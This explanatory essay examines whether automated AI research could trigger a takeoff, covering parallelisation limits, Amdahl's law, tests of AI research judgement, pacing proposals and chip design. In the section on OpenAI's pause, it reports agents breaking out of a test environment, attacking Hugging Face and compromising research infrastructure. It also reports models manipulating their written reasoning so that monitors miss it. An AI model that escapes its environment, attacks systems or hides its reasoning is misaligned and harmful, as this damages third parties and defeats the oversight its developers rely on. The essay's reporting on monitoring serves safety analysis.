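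The company could try to avoid waiting by running follow-up experiments before it knew which ones it needed. If every experiment has ten plausible follow-ups, looking five rounds ahead means covering 100,000 sequences, and looking ten rounds ahead means covering ten billion. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Phil Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, considers the extreme case of a laboratory that tries every possible model and keeps the best. Even if each of a model's ten trillion parameters could only be a 0 or a 1, there would be $2^{10\text{ trillion}}$ models to try. Storing them all with today's technology would take a structure so large that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

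Each training run also has a minimum length, because training adjusts a model over many steps and each step starts from where the last one ended. Trammell calls this chain of steps serial depth. Extra chips let a company run more experiments at the same time, but getting through the chain sooner takes better technology, such as faster chips.

Better software can also shorten the wait. If a new algorithm reaches the same result in half as many steps, the twenty experiments take thirty days instead of sixty. Waits would therefore tend to shrink during a software takeoff, unless researchers used the time saved to test larger models. Even sixty days is short compared with the years it takes to build a chip factory.

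### Trammell's limit on parallel work

Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results. Two teams that discover the same algorithm have produced only one algorithm, whereas a factory that doubles its workers, machines and materials can at least double its output by doing the same thing twice.

The Jones equation allows for some duplicated effort, but, as Ho and Whitfill objected, it sets no limit on how much work can go on in parallel. Trammell also finds the lack of a limit implausible. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would help by letting them test many changes at once. Trammell calls such aids parallelization technology.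 Another example is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project.

In his model, progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research input or the technology for dividing it up:

$$E = \min(F, P)$$

As before, $F$ is research input. $P$ is the most input that existing tools and methods can put to use at once, and $E$ is the amount that contributes to the research. If a company has a million AI researchers but its tools can coordinate only 50,000 of them, it gets the work of 50,000.

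Trammell thinks that $P$ has usually kept up in the past, so that a lack of researchers held back progress more than a lack of ways to organise them. Automation could change this by making the number of researchers grow much faster. He distinguishes three cases:

- If $P$ grows at least as fast as research input, the conventional result stands, and progress accelerates whenever the returns to research are above 1.
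- If $P$ grows more slowly than research input but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion still happens, but it takes longer.
- If $P$ grows only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

A simplified model based on the Jones equation shows how much the difference could matter. As in the earlier example, $r$ is 1.2, $\lambda$ is 1 and the first doubling of software efficiency takes three months. Research input doubles whenever software efficiency does. In every row except the first, $P$ is the scarcer quantity from the start.

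| Growth of $P$ each time software efficiency doubles | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times or more | 0.89 times | about 19 months |
| 1.87 times | 0.95 times | about 25 months |
| 1.78 times | the same | 30 months |
| 1.41 times | 1.26 times | about 105 months |

The first three rows correspond to Trammell's cases. In the last row, $P$ grows too slowly even for steady exponential growth. More generally, if $P$ grows in proportion to $A^{\theta}$, with $\theta$ below 1, progress accelerates only when $\theta r$ is above 1. An estimate of $r$ below 1 therefore still rules out an explosion on fixed inputs, but an estimate above 1 is not enough to establish one. Nobody has a good estimate of $\theta$, and Trammell says researchers have barely studied the question.

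He grants that machine teams would have large advantages over human ones. New copies can start with the same knowledge and context and share code and experiment records, all without years of education. They presumably won't leave to found a competitor, and some models of economic growth suggest this would help technological progress a great deal. Each copy could also become more intelligent, or better at choosing research directions, much faster than people can.

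The move from human to machine teams could therefore raise $P$ sharply, but only once. That might still be enough for a very fast takeoff. If $P$ rose a thousandfold and then stopped rising, software efficiency could double about ten times before research input reached the limit, which would take about 19 months with the figures above.

Identical copies of an AI tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He thinks AI teams are currently much less varied in their thinking than human teams of the same size, but expects further training could eventually make them more varied.

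He proposes measuring the limit by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same amount of time to work on a well-defined problem, such as training NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently. The results would show how many agents can work together before they start to duplicate work or get in each other's way, and whether better coordination tools raise that number. Keeping the time fixed helps to separate the inefficiency of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The test would measure the effects of coordination better than those of waiting, since experiments on leading models take much longer than experiments on a small one.

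### How one human task caps the speed-up

Suppose a research project used to take 100 hours, of which people spent 90 on coding, running experiments and analysing data, and 10 on choosing what to test and checking the results. AI takes over the 90 hours of work and does it ten times as fast, while people still do the other 10. The project now takes 19 hours, about a fifth as long as before. If the AI becomes a hundred times as fast as people, the project takes 10.9 hours. Even if the AI worked instantly, the project would still take 10 hours, so the total speed-up cannot exceed tenfold.

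Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If $h$ is the share of the original work that people keep and $s$ is the speed-up of everything else, the total speed-up is

$$S = \frac{1}{h + \frac{1-h}{s}}$$

| Share of the original work that people keep | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI works instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.7 times | 3.3 times | 3.3 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
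| 5% | 6.9 times | 17 times | 20 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

Under this law, Cotra's rough estimate that researchers at Anthropic work ten times as fast could be right only if less than a tenth of the original work still needed people. The law is the strictest case of the formula Kwa used for coding, with the elasticity of substitution set to zero, so nothing the AI does can make up for a missing hour of human work. The cap on speed is looser if, for example, researchers can spend less time choosing experiments and make up for it by running more. Hiring more people would allow more projects at once, but a company can't train good reviewers as quickly as it can start new AI agents.

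Code review became a bottleneck at Anthropic, and staff now come up with far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue. Anthropic has given part of the reviewing to Claude, which reads proposed changes to the company's code. A retrospective test found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai website. That is a real gain, because skilled engineers had missed all of these bugs. But Claude would have missed the rest too, which is a reason to keep people involved even if they are slow.

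### Can AI decide what to try next?

Anthropic tested Claude's research judgement on 129 moments from real working sessions between January and March 2026. In each session, a researcher was using Claude to investigate an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing, and took what turned out to be a detour. Anthropic showed various Claude models only the work before the detour and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher proposed the better step.

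Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time. Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. The test used so few moments that each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points, but the comparison between models is more reliable because they were all tested on the same moments.

The comparison favoured the models, because Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher's choice left room for improvement. Anthropic also tested 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, mainly to check whether the judge favoured other copies of Claude. On these, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. That makes a strong bias towards Claude less likely, but it also shows how much a company could lose by letting the AI decide everything. Researchers can't tell in advance which kind of moment they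 are in, and if the two kinds were equally common, a model with these scores would beat the researcher about 42% of the time.

A second experiment gave AI agents much more freedom. Anthropic asked them to work on an open problem in AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. Progress was measured by how much of the gap they recovered between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If those were 60 and 80 points, recovering half the gap would mean the strong model scored 70 when trained by the weak supervisor.

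Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97%, proposing their own hypotheses, running the tests and sharing their findings with one another. They worked for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing, or a little over $22 an hour. This shows that a company can buy a lot of successful experimentation quite cheaply. It doesn't show that an agent is better than a researcher hour for hour, because the agents had about ten times as many hours if the two people worked ordinary forty-hour weeks.

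However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic sells. A researcher choosing a company's research direction has no ready-made score to improve and has to guess which small-scale results will still hold in a much larger model.

### A lasting limit or one more skill?

These results could mean that judgement will remain a human task for a long time, or that AI is learning it the way it learned to code. Anthropic considers both possible. It acknowledges that more computing power and data might never give a model the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one, in which case further progress would need a new idea as important as the Transformer.

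The case for a lasting limit rests largely on how AI systems learn. They improve fastest where a computer can check the answer, and nobody can quickly check whether a research direction was good. *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI can surpass people without limit only on easily verifiable tasks. Automated research would then speed up the kinds of improvement that AI companies already make, but would lead to superintelligence only if those improvements would have led there anyway. Similarly, Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, rejects the common inference that superintelligence in every field would soon follow the automation of AI research.

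In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, agrees with part of this argument, writing that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than hard-to-measure ones. Yet he also strongly expects that the present speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, so he evidently doesn't regard the difficulty as decisive.

Anthropic, however, points out that AI has already learned several skills that once seemed out of reach, such as explaining why a joke is funny. On Anthropic's most open-ended coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026, as judged by another copy of Claude. Anthropic also argues that great insights in AI research, like the Transformer, come years apart, and that most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing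 it.

Anthropic adds that progress would keep compounding even if Claude never acquired good research judgement, because people could spend most of their time on the small part of the work that sets the direction. This claim goes too far. If that part was originally 5% of the work and people still have to do it, Amdahl's law caps the speed-up at 20 times. That could produce a fast takeoff, but the acceleration would stop at that limit unless the human share of the work kept shrinking.

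Abundant chips could partly make up for poor judgement. If one in five of a good researcher's experiments leads to an improvement and only one in twenty of the AI's does, the AI needs four times as many experiments to make the same progress. A company with spare computing power might run the extra experiments to avoid waiting for people. A shortage of chips makes human judgement more valuable, which gives the company more reason to wait.

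The rise from 51% to 64% makes it unlikely that judgement is permanently beyond AI. The 20% result better indicates whether a company could have done without human judgement in spring 2026, and it suggests that handing every decision to AI then would have made research worse. Repeating that test with each new model would show whether AI is closing the gap where human judgement is strongest.

### OpenAI's pause

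People can also slow research deliberately. OpenAI did so in summer 2026, after its AI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 July, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service that its training depended on, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It also paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

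Much of OpenAI's research continued. According to the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August, but smaller training runs and evaluations continued. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that other research and product work also continued. The new security measures required a lot of engineering and delayed research on the most advanced models.

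On 7 August OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and it restricted work on Astra to more secure computing environments. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. These figures, from OpenAI's September account of its research, imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing power in the training work OpenAI analysed, and that total use fell by only about 2%.

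OpenAI concludes that computing power remains valuable and will naturally move to other uses when new controls are introduced. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* adds that this happened inside a company that wanted its restrictions to work. The data cover a single week and show what the chips were used for, but they don't measure how much useful research resulted. Still, restricting the company's most capable model evidently did not leave many of its chips idle.

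How much a restriction on large models slows a takeoff depends on how well results from weaker models carry over to stronger ones. If they carry over well, researchers can keep finding improvements on weaker models during a pause and apply them when it ends, so the pause delays the next model but loses little research. If they don't, work on weaker models can't make up for much of the lost research, and the pause slows the takeoff more. A software takeoff that relies on small experiments would need results to carry over well, so restrictions on large models would be less effective against it.

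The permanent safeguards slow research less than the pause did. OpenAI's new monitoring system checks AI activity for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or destructive behaviour, and needs roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. If a company monitored everything it ran, its chips could do about a sixth less work. This would slow a takeoff slightly but wouldn't keep it from accelerating. When the system raises one of its most serious alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Half an hour hardly matters in a training run that lasts for weeks, but it would matter more if AI could do a week's research in an afternoon.

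### Calls to slow down

Pachocki wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment (making AI behave as people intend) or monitoring well enough to continue at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies agreed on shared safety standards, which he wanted auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce.

He also expected confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress. OpenAI relies heavily on reading the reasoning that models write down as they work. This is becoming less reliable, partly because newer models are better at manipulating their reasoning and can do more of it without writing it down. A company that refused to train models it could not monitor would therefore have to slow down more as its models improved, unless monitoring improved too. But Pachocki also argued that the need to build defences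 against other AI systems was the strongest reason to train smarter models quickly. Kahn (2026) observes in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI hasn't fully resolved the tension between these positions.

A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar appeal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wanted companies to improve their models' abilities more slowly, but not to halt training. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were then too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. Current models can act on their own and sometimes deceive people, so researchers can now study these problems directly. He wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

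Under his plan, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The evaluators could check whether a company was keeping a promise to slow down, but they would not slow anything by themselves.

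OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk supported the appeal, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*. Clark reports that about 1,337 employees of AI companies also asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI research. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to letting the AI industry police itself and noted that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted Amodei's appeal with METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

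### A waiting period between generations

Anthropic announced a more concrete restriction on 30 November. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable. Michael Parekh (2026) explains in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that safety and security work is exempt. Amodei recommended a longer wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

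A fixed wait has little effect on a slow cycle but a large effect on a fast one. The table assumes that work on the next model can't begin until the wait is over.

| Time to build the next model without a wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 134 days | 180 days | 210 days |
| 30 days | 44 days | 90 days | 120 days |
| 5 days | 19 days | 65 days | 95 days |

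If a company produces one model every four months, a 14-day wait adds only 12% to each cycle. But a company that observed the wait could complete at most about 26 generations a year, however fast the AI became. A 60-day wait would limit it to about six, and a 90-day wait to about four. As Ord showed, the mathematical models that reach infinity need the time for each cycle to shrink towards zero, and a fixed wait prevents that.

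The actual delay would be shorter than in the table because the previous model could keep doing research during the wait. The effect would also depend heavily on what counts as a new model. If the rule covered only models that were significantly more capable, a company could presumably still adopt an algorithm that let it run twice as many copies of an existing one. Efficiency gains would then keep feeding back into research while gains in capability were delayed.

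Anthropic also postponed the start of its next model's main training from November to January at the earliest, to improve security and alignment. It moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to safety and security, with over 100 more to follow. Unlike a delay to one training run, this reduces the labour available for capability research. Parekh notes that Amodei described these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. Anthropic could therefore drop them if competitors moved ahead.

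### Who could force a delay?

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, regulators can already restrict a general-purpose AI model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. They can also require a company to reduce serious risks, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, and make the company's own promises to do so legally binding. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that the enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026 and include fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue.

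Removing a model from the European market would cost its developer money, which could slow later research. Removal alone would not stop the developer from using the model internally to build a better one, and a software takeoff would happen mostly inside the company. A binding promise might also limit internal use, for instance if a company offered to observe a waiting period and the Commission accepted the offer as a way of reducing risk.

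*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law aimed more directly at internal research. It would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators. Companies would have to wait before using new models for AI research, and could pass set limits on capability only after matching improvements in safety. According to Parekh, companies would have to assess the risks every time they started training a leading model or using it internally, and testers could block training as well as release. Such a law could stop the most advanced training runs, but research on weaker models would continue, as it did at OpenAI.

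American AI legislation has largely stalled. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) thinks this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, though the White House may resist.

Amodei considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Anthropic says it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Companies in several countries would have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. Verification would be difficult because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a company that kept going in secret could take the lead.

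By Amodei's own estimate, as Parekh reports it, the gap between leading American companies seldom exceeds a few months, and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to twelve. If each 90-day wait delayed American companies by the full 90 days while Chinese developers kept their current pace, two waits would use up a six-month lead.

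## Could better or more plentiful chips start or sustain a takeoff?

More computing power would loosen many of the limits on automated research. A company with more chips could run more AI researchers and more of their experiments, and faster chips would shorten the experiments that have to run in order. Writers on takeoff make two independent claims about hardware: that cheap computing power determines when human-level AI arrives, and that AI could then improve chips, or build more of them, quickly enough to drive an explosion.

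### When the software comes last

Vinge, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff had all argued that better hardware would lead to AI. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) restated the argument in two steps. Within several decades, hardware progress would make it cheap to buy more processing power than a human brain has. Someone would then probably write the software for human-level AI within another twenty years, which put human-level AI before 2060.

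They doubted that better hardware would lead to better software. In his summary of their work, *Why early singularities are softer* (aleph.se, 2010), Sandberg notes that hardware capacity had grown about a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science about 20-fold, without an equally radical gain in machine intelligence. Perhaps progress in AI depended on rare ideas, which come from experiments done one after another, so ten thousand people working for one year probably can't match a thousand working for ten.

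Shulman and Sandberg concluded that a takeoff would start at about the pace of Moore's law if it came early, but suddenly if it came late. If the software is ready as soon as somebody can afford the hardware, the first human-level AI will use nearly all the computing power its makers can get, and they will have to wait for more chips before they can run many copies. If the software takes decades longer, hardware will keep getting cheaper in the meantime. This creates a hardware overhang, which lets whoever finds the missing idea run a great many copies at once. They thought it hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that was both late and smooth.

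Suppose one copy of a human-level AI needs all the computing power a leading project can afford today, and the same money buys twice as much every two years.

| When the software arrives | Copies the project can run on the first day |
|---|---|
| Now | 1 |
| In 10 years | 32 |
| In 20 years | about 1,000 |
| In 40 years | about 1 million |

If the software arrives now, the project needs twenty years of hardware progress to run a thousand copies, whereas if it arrives in twenty years, the project can run them immediately. The project could also run fewer copies at higher speed, since software, unlike a brain, can move to faster hardware. Salamon (2011) made this point and added that most AI researchers at the time suspected software was the bottleneck. If they had been right, a large overhang would have been building up.

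### Do today's models leave an overhang?

Some of the most important ideas in AI needed large amounts of computing power before they paid off, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the Transformer. Companies therefore train their leading models on about as many chips as they can afford, which leaves no large stock of idle hardware for a new idea to exploit. By Shulman and Sandberg's reasoning, a takeoff from here should start gradually.

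But they expected the makers of the first human-level AI to have little computing power left for extra copies, and that now looks unlikely, because the chips that trained a model can afterwards run many copies of it. The number of copies is the computing power available divided by the computing power each copy needs:

$$N = \frac{C}{c}$$

Forethought supposes that training the first AI to match top human experts takes $10^{29}$ arithmetic operations and about three months, or 7.9 million seconds. The training chips must therefore perform about $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations a second. The table shows how many copies of the AI the same chips could run after training.

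| Operations per second for one copy working at human pace | Copies on the same chips |
|---|---|
| $10^{15}$ | about 13 million |
| $10^{18}$ | about 13,000 |
| $10^{20}$ | about 130 |

The figure of $10^{15}$ operations a second roughly matches Forethought's estimate that a person's learning takes $10^{24}$ operations, spread over thirty years. The first human-level systems would probably be much less efficient. Even if each needed $10^{18}$ operations a second, the company would still gain a workforce larger than most research organisations.

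This overhang is smaller than it looks because chips can't train the next model, test ideas or serve customers while they are running AI researchers. A company could take chips away from its customers, but it would lose the revenue.

A larger overhang could still appear if someone discovered a kind of AI that needed far less computing power than today's models. It could run in the data centres built for today's models, and if each copy needed a thousandth of the computation, hardware for 13,000 copies would run 13 million. This is Shulman and Sandberg's sudden takeoff, and it would be more abrupt the more companies had spent on chips beforehand.

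### Three feedback loops

Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill examined the other claim, that AI could improve its own hardware, in Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (March 2025). They compared the software loop with two hardware loops. In the chip technology loop, AI does all the research and design work at companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print circuits onto silicon. In the chip production loop, AI and robots also do the physical work, from mining the raw materials to building and running the factories.

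| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates on its own | Room before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new leading model | about 50% | about 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | Many months to bring new technology into factories and print the chips | about 65% | about 6 orders of magnitude |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | about 80% | about 5 orders of magnitude |

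The chances apply after full automation and leave out obstacles such as regulation and war. The last column measures growth in effective compute. The limit on chip production assumes energy is captured on Earth. Collecting all the sun's output in space would raise that limit by about nine orders of magnitude.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect AI to take over the work in the order shown in the table. Software research happens entirely on computers, and AI companies can record their own staff doing it and train models on the results. Chip research is harder to automate because its tasks are more varied and much of the knowledge passes from experienced engineers to apprentices outside the AI companies. Its experiments must also be done physically. Chip production needs advanced robots as well, and robotics has progressed slowly. A company in a hurry would also put its effort into software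 first because it gives results soonest.

The slower loops are more likely to accelerate. If robots can build every part of a chip factory, including more robots, then doubling their number can double their output, and any improvement in their design raises output further. Scarce raw materials could slow this growth, although in the past innovation has more than made up for shortages.

For chip technology, Forethought estimates that each doubling of research input has produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar. These returns of about 5 are well above most estimates for software. But the input included laboratories and equipment as well as researchers, and AI would at first multiply only the researchers. The Cobb-Douglas correction used earlier for fixed experiment compute reduces returns of 5 to 2.5 if labour supplies half the input, and to 1 if it supplies a fifth.

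### How the loops strengthen each other

Two loops can accelerate together even if neither would alone. Suppose every doubling of research input brings 0.6 doublings of software efficiency and 0.6 of chip efficiency. Either loop alone would slow down, but together they bring 1.2 doublings in the amount of AI labour, so each round of research supports a larger one. Forethought puts the chance that software and chip technology would accelerate together at about 75%, and at about 90% with chip production added.

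More chips would also help software research where it seems weakest, by supplying compute for experiments. Let $g_C$ be the growth rate of computing power. If AI does all the research labour, software and chips both increase the supply of that labour. Under Cobb-Douglas, with labour's share $\alpha$ and returns to software research $r$, software growth settles at

$$g_A = \frac{r\,g_C}{1-\alpha r}$$

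as long as $\alpha r$ is below 1. Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI were $r = 0.95$, $\alpha = 0.33$ and $g_C = 1.3$ a year. With chips fixed, those figures made the software loop fizzle. If computing power kept growing at 1.3 a year, software would instead settle at a growth rate of 1.8, which is about sixfold a year, compared with threefold before automation.

That progress would be fast but steady, and would accelerate only if the supply of chips did too. The result also assumes that AI labour can make up for a shortage of experiments. If the elasticity of substitution is below 1, the shortage eventually limits progress, and software growth settles at $r\,g_C$, or about 1.2 a year. Software would then improve only slightly faster under full automation than it did with human researchers.

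### A slow start and a fast finish

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe three scenarios that they find fairly plausible. In the gradual scenario, neither software nor chip technology is enough to accelerate progress, which continues at about its 2020 to 2024 pace until robots are building chip factories, then speeds up for years. In the bumpy one, a rapid software explosion ends after about three orders of magnitude of improvement, and hardware slowly takes over. In the rapid one, software improves by six orders of magnitude or more within months, and the resulting AI finds ways to shorten the delays in making chips before software progress fades.

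The gradual scenario can end as fast as the others because there is so much room for growth. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips first takes two years to double, and each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before.

| Doubling | How long it takes | Time since the start | Size of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 24 months | 2 years | 2 times |
| 5th | 10 months | 6.7 years | 32 times |
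| 10th | 3 months | 8.9 years | about 1,000 times |
| 17th | 3 weeks | 9.8 years | about 130,000 times |

Seventeen doublings make about five orders of magnitude, which is roughly how much Forethought thinks chip production on Earth could grow. Most of the growth happens in the last year, so the first five years would look little like an explosion.

The example assumes that construction times shrink as quickly as the arithmetic requires, until robots can double the world's stock of chips in three weeks. As evidence that something like this is possible, Forethought points to fruit flies, whose populations can double within days, brains included, though it acknowledges that a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software as a chip can. The comparison shows that physics allows very fast copying, but not whether anyone could build a chip factory that works that way. At the theoretical limit Forethought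 considers, effective compute would double about once a day, roughly a hundred times as fast as in recent years.

Forethought calls the chances and the limits "very rough". It got the 12 orders of magnitude for software by adding an assumed gap of five between the first expert-level AI and a human brain to a guess that software could improve by another seven beyond the brain. A few months later, Forethought used a range of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude in the simulation of a software explosion described earlier.

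The estimate for chip technology has a firmer basis in physics, but only about two of the six orders of magnitude are available with the current approach to making chips. The rest would mean approaching Landauer's limit, the least energy that physics allows for erasing one bit of information. If engineers couldn't get beyond the current approach, chip technology would have room for fewer than seven doublings and might stop improving before its acceleration made much difference.

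### AI in chip design before 2026

AI has helped design chips for several years. In a 2021 *Nature* paper, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google described the system now called AlphaChip, which learned by trial and error to arrange the large blocks of a chip. They reported that in less than six hours it produced layouts as good as or better than those that took human experts months. Google has used it on several generations of its own AI chips.

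Other specialists disputed the result. In 2023 Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce the method and found that older techniques and commercial software often did better. Google's researchers replied that the San Diego team had not trained the system on other chips first, as the original method required, and had used far less computing power. Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute, because Google's chip designs are confidential. Even if AlphaChip does everything its creators reported, it handles only one stage of chip design.

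Companies used language models for a wider range of tasks. Merritt's *Silicon Volley* describes how Nvidia trained some on its internal documents to help its engineers. In 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, in which a language model proposes changes to code and an automatic test scores them. It removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit that engineers had already optimised, and Google added the change to a forthcoming chip. AlphaEvolve also made an important piece of software for training Google's Gemini models 23% faster, but that cut total training time by only 1%. An improvement to one component usually improves the whole system by less.

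### OpenAI's chip and AMD's

OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom went further with Jalapeño, a chip for running language models, announced in June 2026. OpenAI (2026) wrote that the design took nine months from start to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory, and that OpenAI's models had accelerated "parts of" the work. According to TechTime's *This May Be the Fastest ASIC Development Cycle Ever Achieved*, an advanced chip typically takes 18 to 24 months to develop.

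AI probably accounts for only a small part of the difference. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) counts about 16 months from hiring the team to tape-out, much closer to the usual range. In an interview discussed in *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a modest role for AI. Engineers gave the models components that the engineers had already optimised, and the models used a great deal of computing power to search for better versions. He said this made the circuits considerably smaller and saved weeks.

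OpenAI published more detail in November, in *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* (2026). The Chinese news site ifeng.com reports the main figures. One redesigned multiplier was about 15% smaller in area and ran in one clock cycle instead of two. Together, the changes shrank the circuits in Jalapeño's vector units by about 13% and those in its matrix units by about 10%. OpenAI confirmed these improvements while testing the manufactured chip.

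OpenAI then applied the same approach to the next flagship graphics chip from AMD, Nvidia's main rival. Its models rewrote the code that describes the circuits and improved a combined measure of power, performance and area by up to 14%. OpenAI said this took under five months, when it would usually take about a year. AMD has put some of the changes into designs it recently sent for manufacture. The 14% was the best result for individual blocks, although *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* (Ferreira, 2026) gives the impression that the whole chip improved by that much. Gains on parts of AMD's next flagship general-purpose processor were below 10%.

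AI also writes programs for the finished chip. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that AI-written code for selected parts of one model ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts. Improvements like these reach users sooner than circuit changes because they don't require manufacturing new chips.

### How far is this from a closed loop?

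Jalapeño's overall advantage over rival chips is larger than you would expect from the circuit changes. In OpenAI's tests on three publicly available models, it did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia systems, based on the chips' rated power. A data centre with a fixed power supply could run about 1.7 times as many copies of DeepSeek R1, one of those models. But OpenAI attributes the gains mainly to designing the chip, memory, network and software together around language models, and people led that work.

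Jalapeño would also add more to research labour than to experiments. OpenAI didn't design it for training new models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026), so the company still depends heavily on Nvidia and other suppliers. OpenAI could run more AI researchers on Jalapeño to free other chips for training, which would help somewhat. In August, it expected to have only a limited number of Jalapeño systems in place by the end of the year.

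This loop is slow. OpenAI's models began work on Jalapeño in early 2025, and as of August 2026 the company planned to start installing the chips by the end of the year. On that schedule, the models' work takes almost two years to add computing power. In that time a company could train about seven new models in succession, at three months each.

Better chip designers could remove only part of the delay. If Shan and colleagues are right that design began in mid-2024 and tape-out came about 16 months after hiring, Jalapeño's design went to the factory in late 2025. Manufacturing, testing and preparation for use then take roughly another 14 months. With nine months of design, the full cycle lasts about 23 months. An AI that could do all the design work in a day would still leave the 14 months of later work, making the cycle about 1.6 times as fast.

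The size of each gain matters too. If AI improved every part of a chip by 14% in each generation, the chip's efficiency would not quite double after five generations, which would take more than nine years at 23 months each. Human engineers would add their own improvements, but AI's contribution at that rate is too small to sustain a takeoff.

AI's share of the design work is likely to grow. OpenAI and Synopsys, a leading maker of chip-design software, are building a model that will operate the design tools itself (Uko 2026, *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design*). OpenAI has also tested how well its models can design a complete processor core from a written specification. For now, the company's job advertisement *Software Engineer, AI for Chip Design* describes its aim as helping engineers.

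All of this work concerns circuits and code, where chip research has the shortest delays because a factory can often print a new design without new equipment. Forethought's chip technology loop also requires AI to invent better manufacturing processes and printing machines, which companies must then build and install before they can make improved chips.

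## Does economic pressure speed a takeoff, and could one start in the wider economy?

AI companies pay for chips partly with what they earn from selling AI and partly with money from investors who expect them to earn more later. This money speeds up AI development even while people still do the research, so it could bring a takeoff closer. Some researchers think that automating ordinary work would matter more than automating research, in which case a takeoff would start across the whole economy.

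### The money loop

A company trains a better model and customers pay more for it. The company spends the money on chips and researchers to build a still better model. This loop pays for itself if doubling what the company spends at least doubles what it earns. Otherwise the company needs more money from investors every year.

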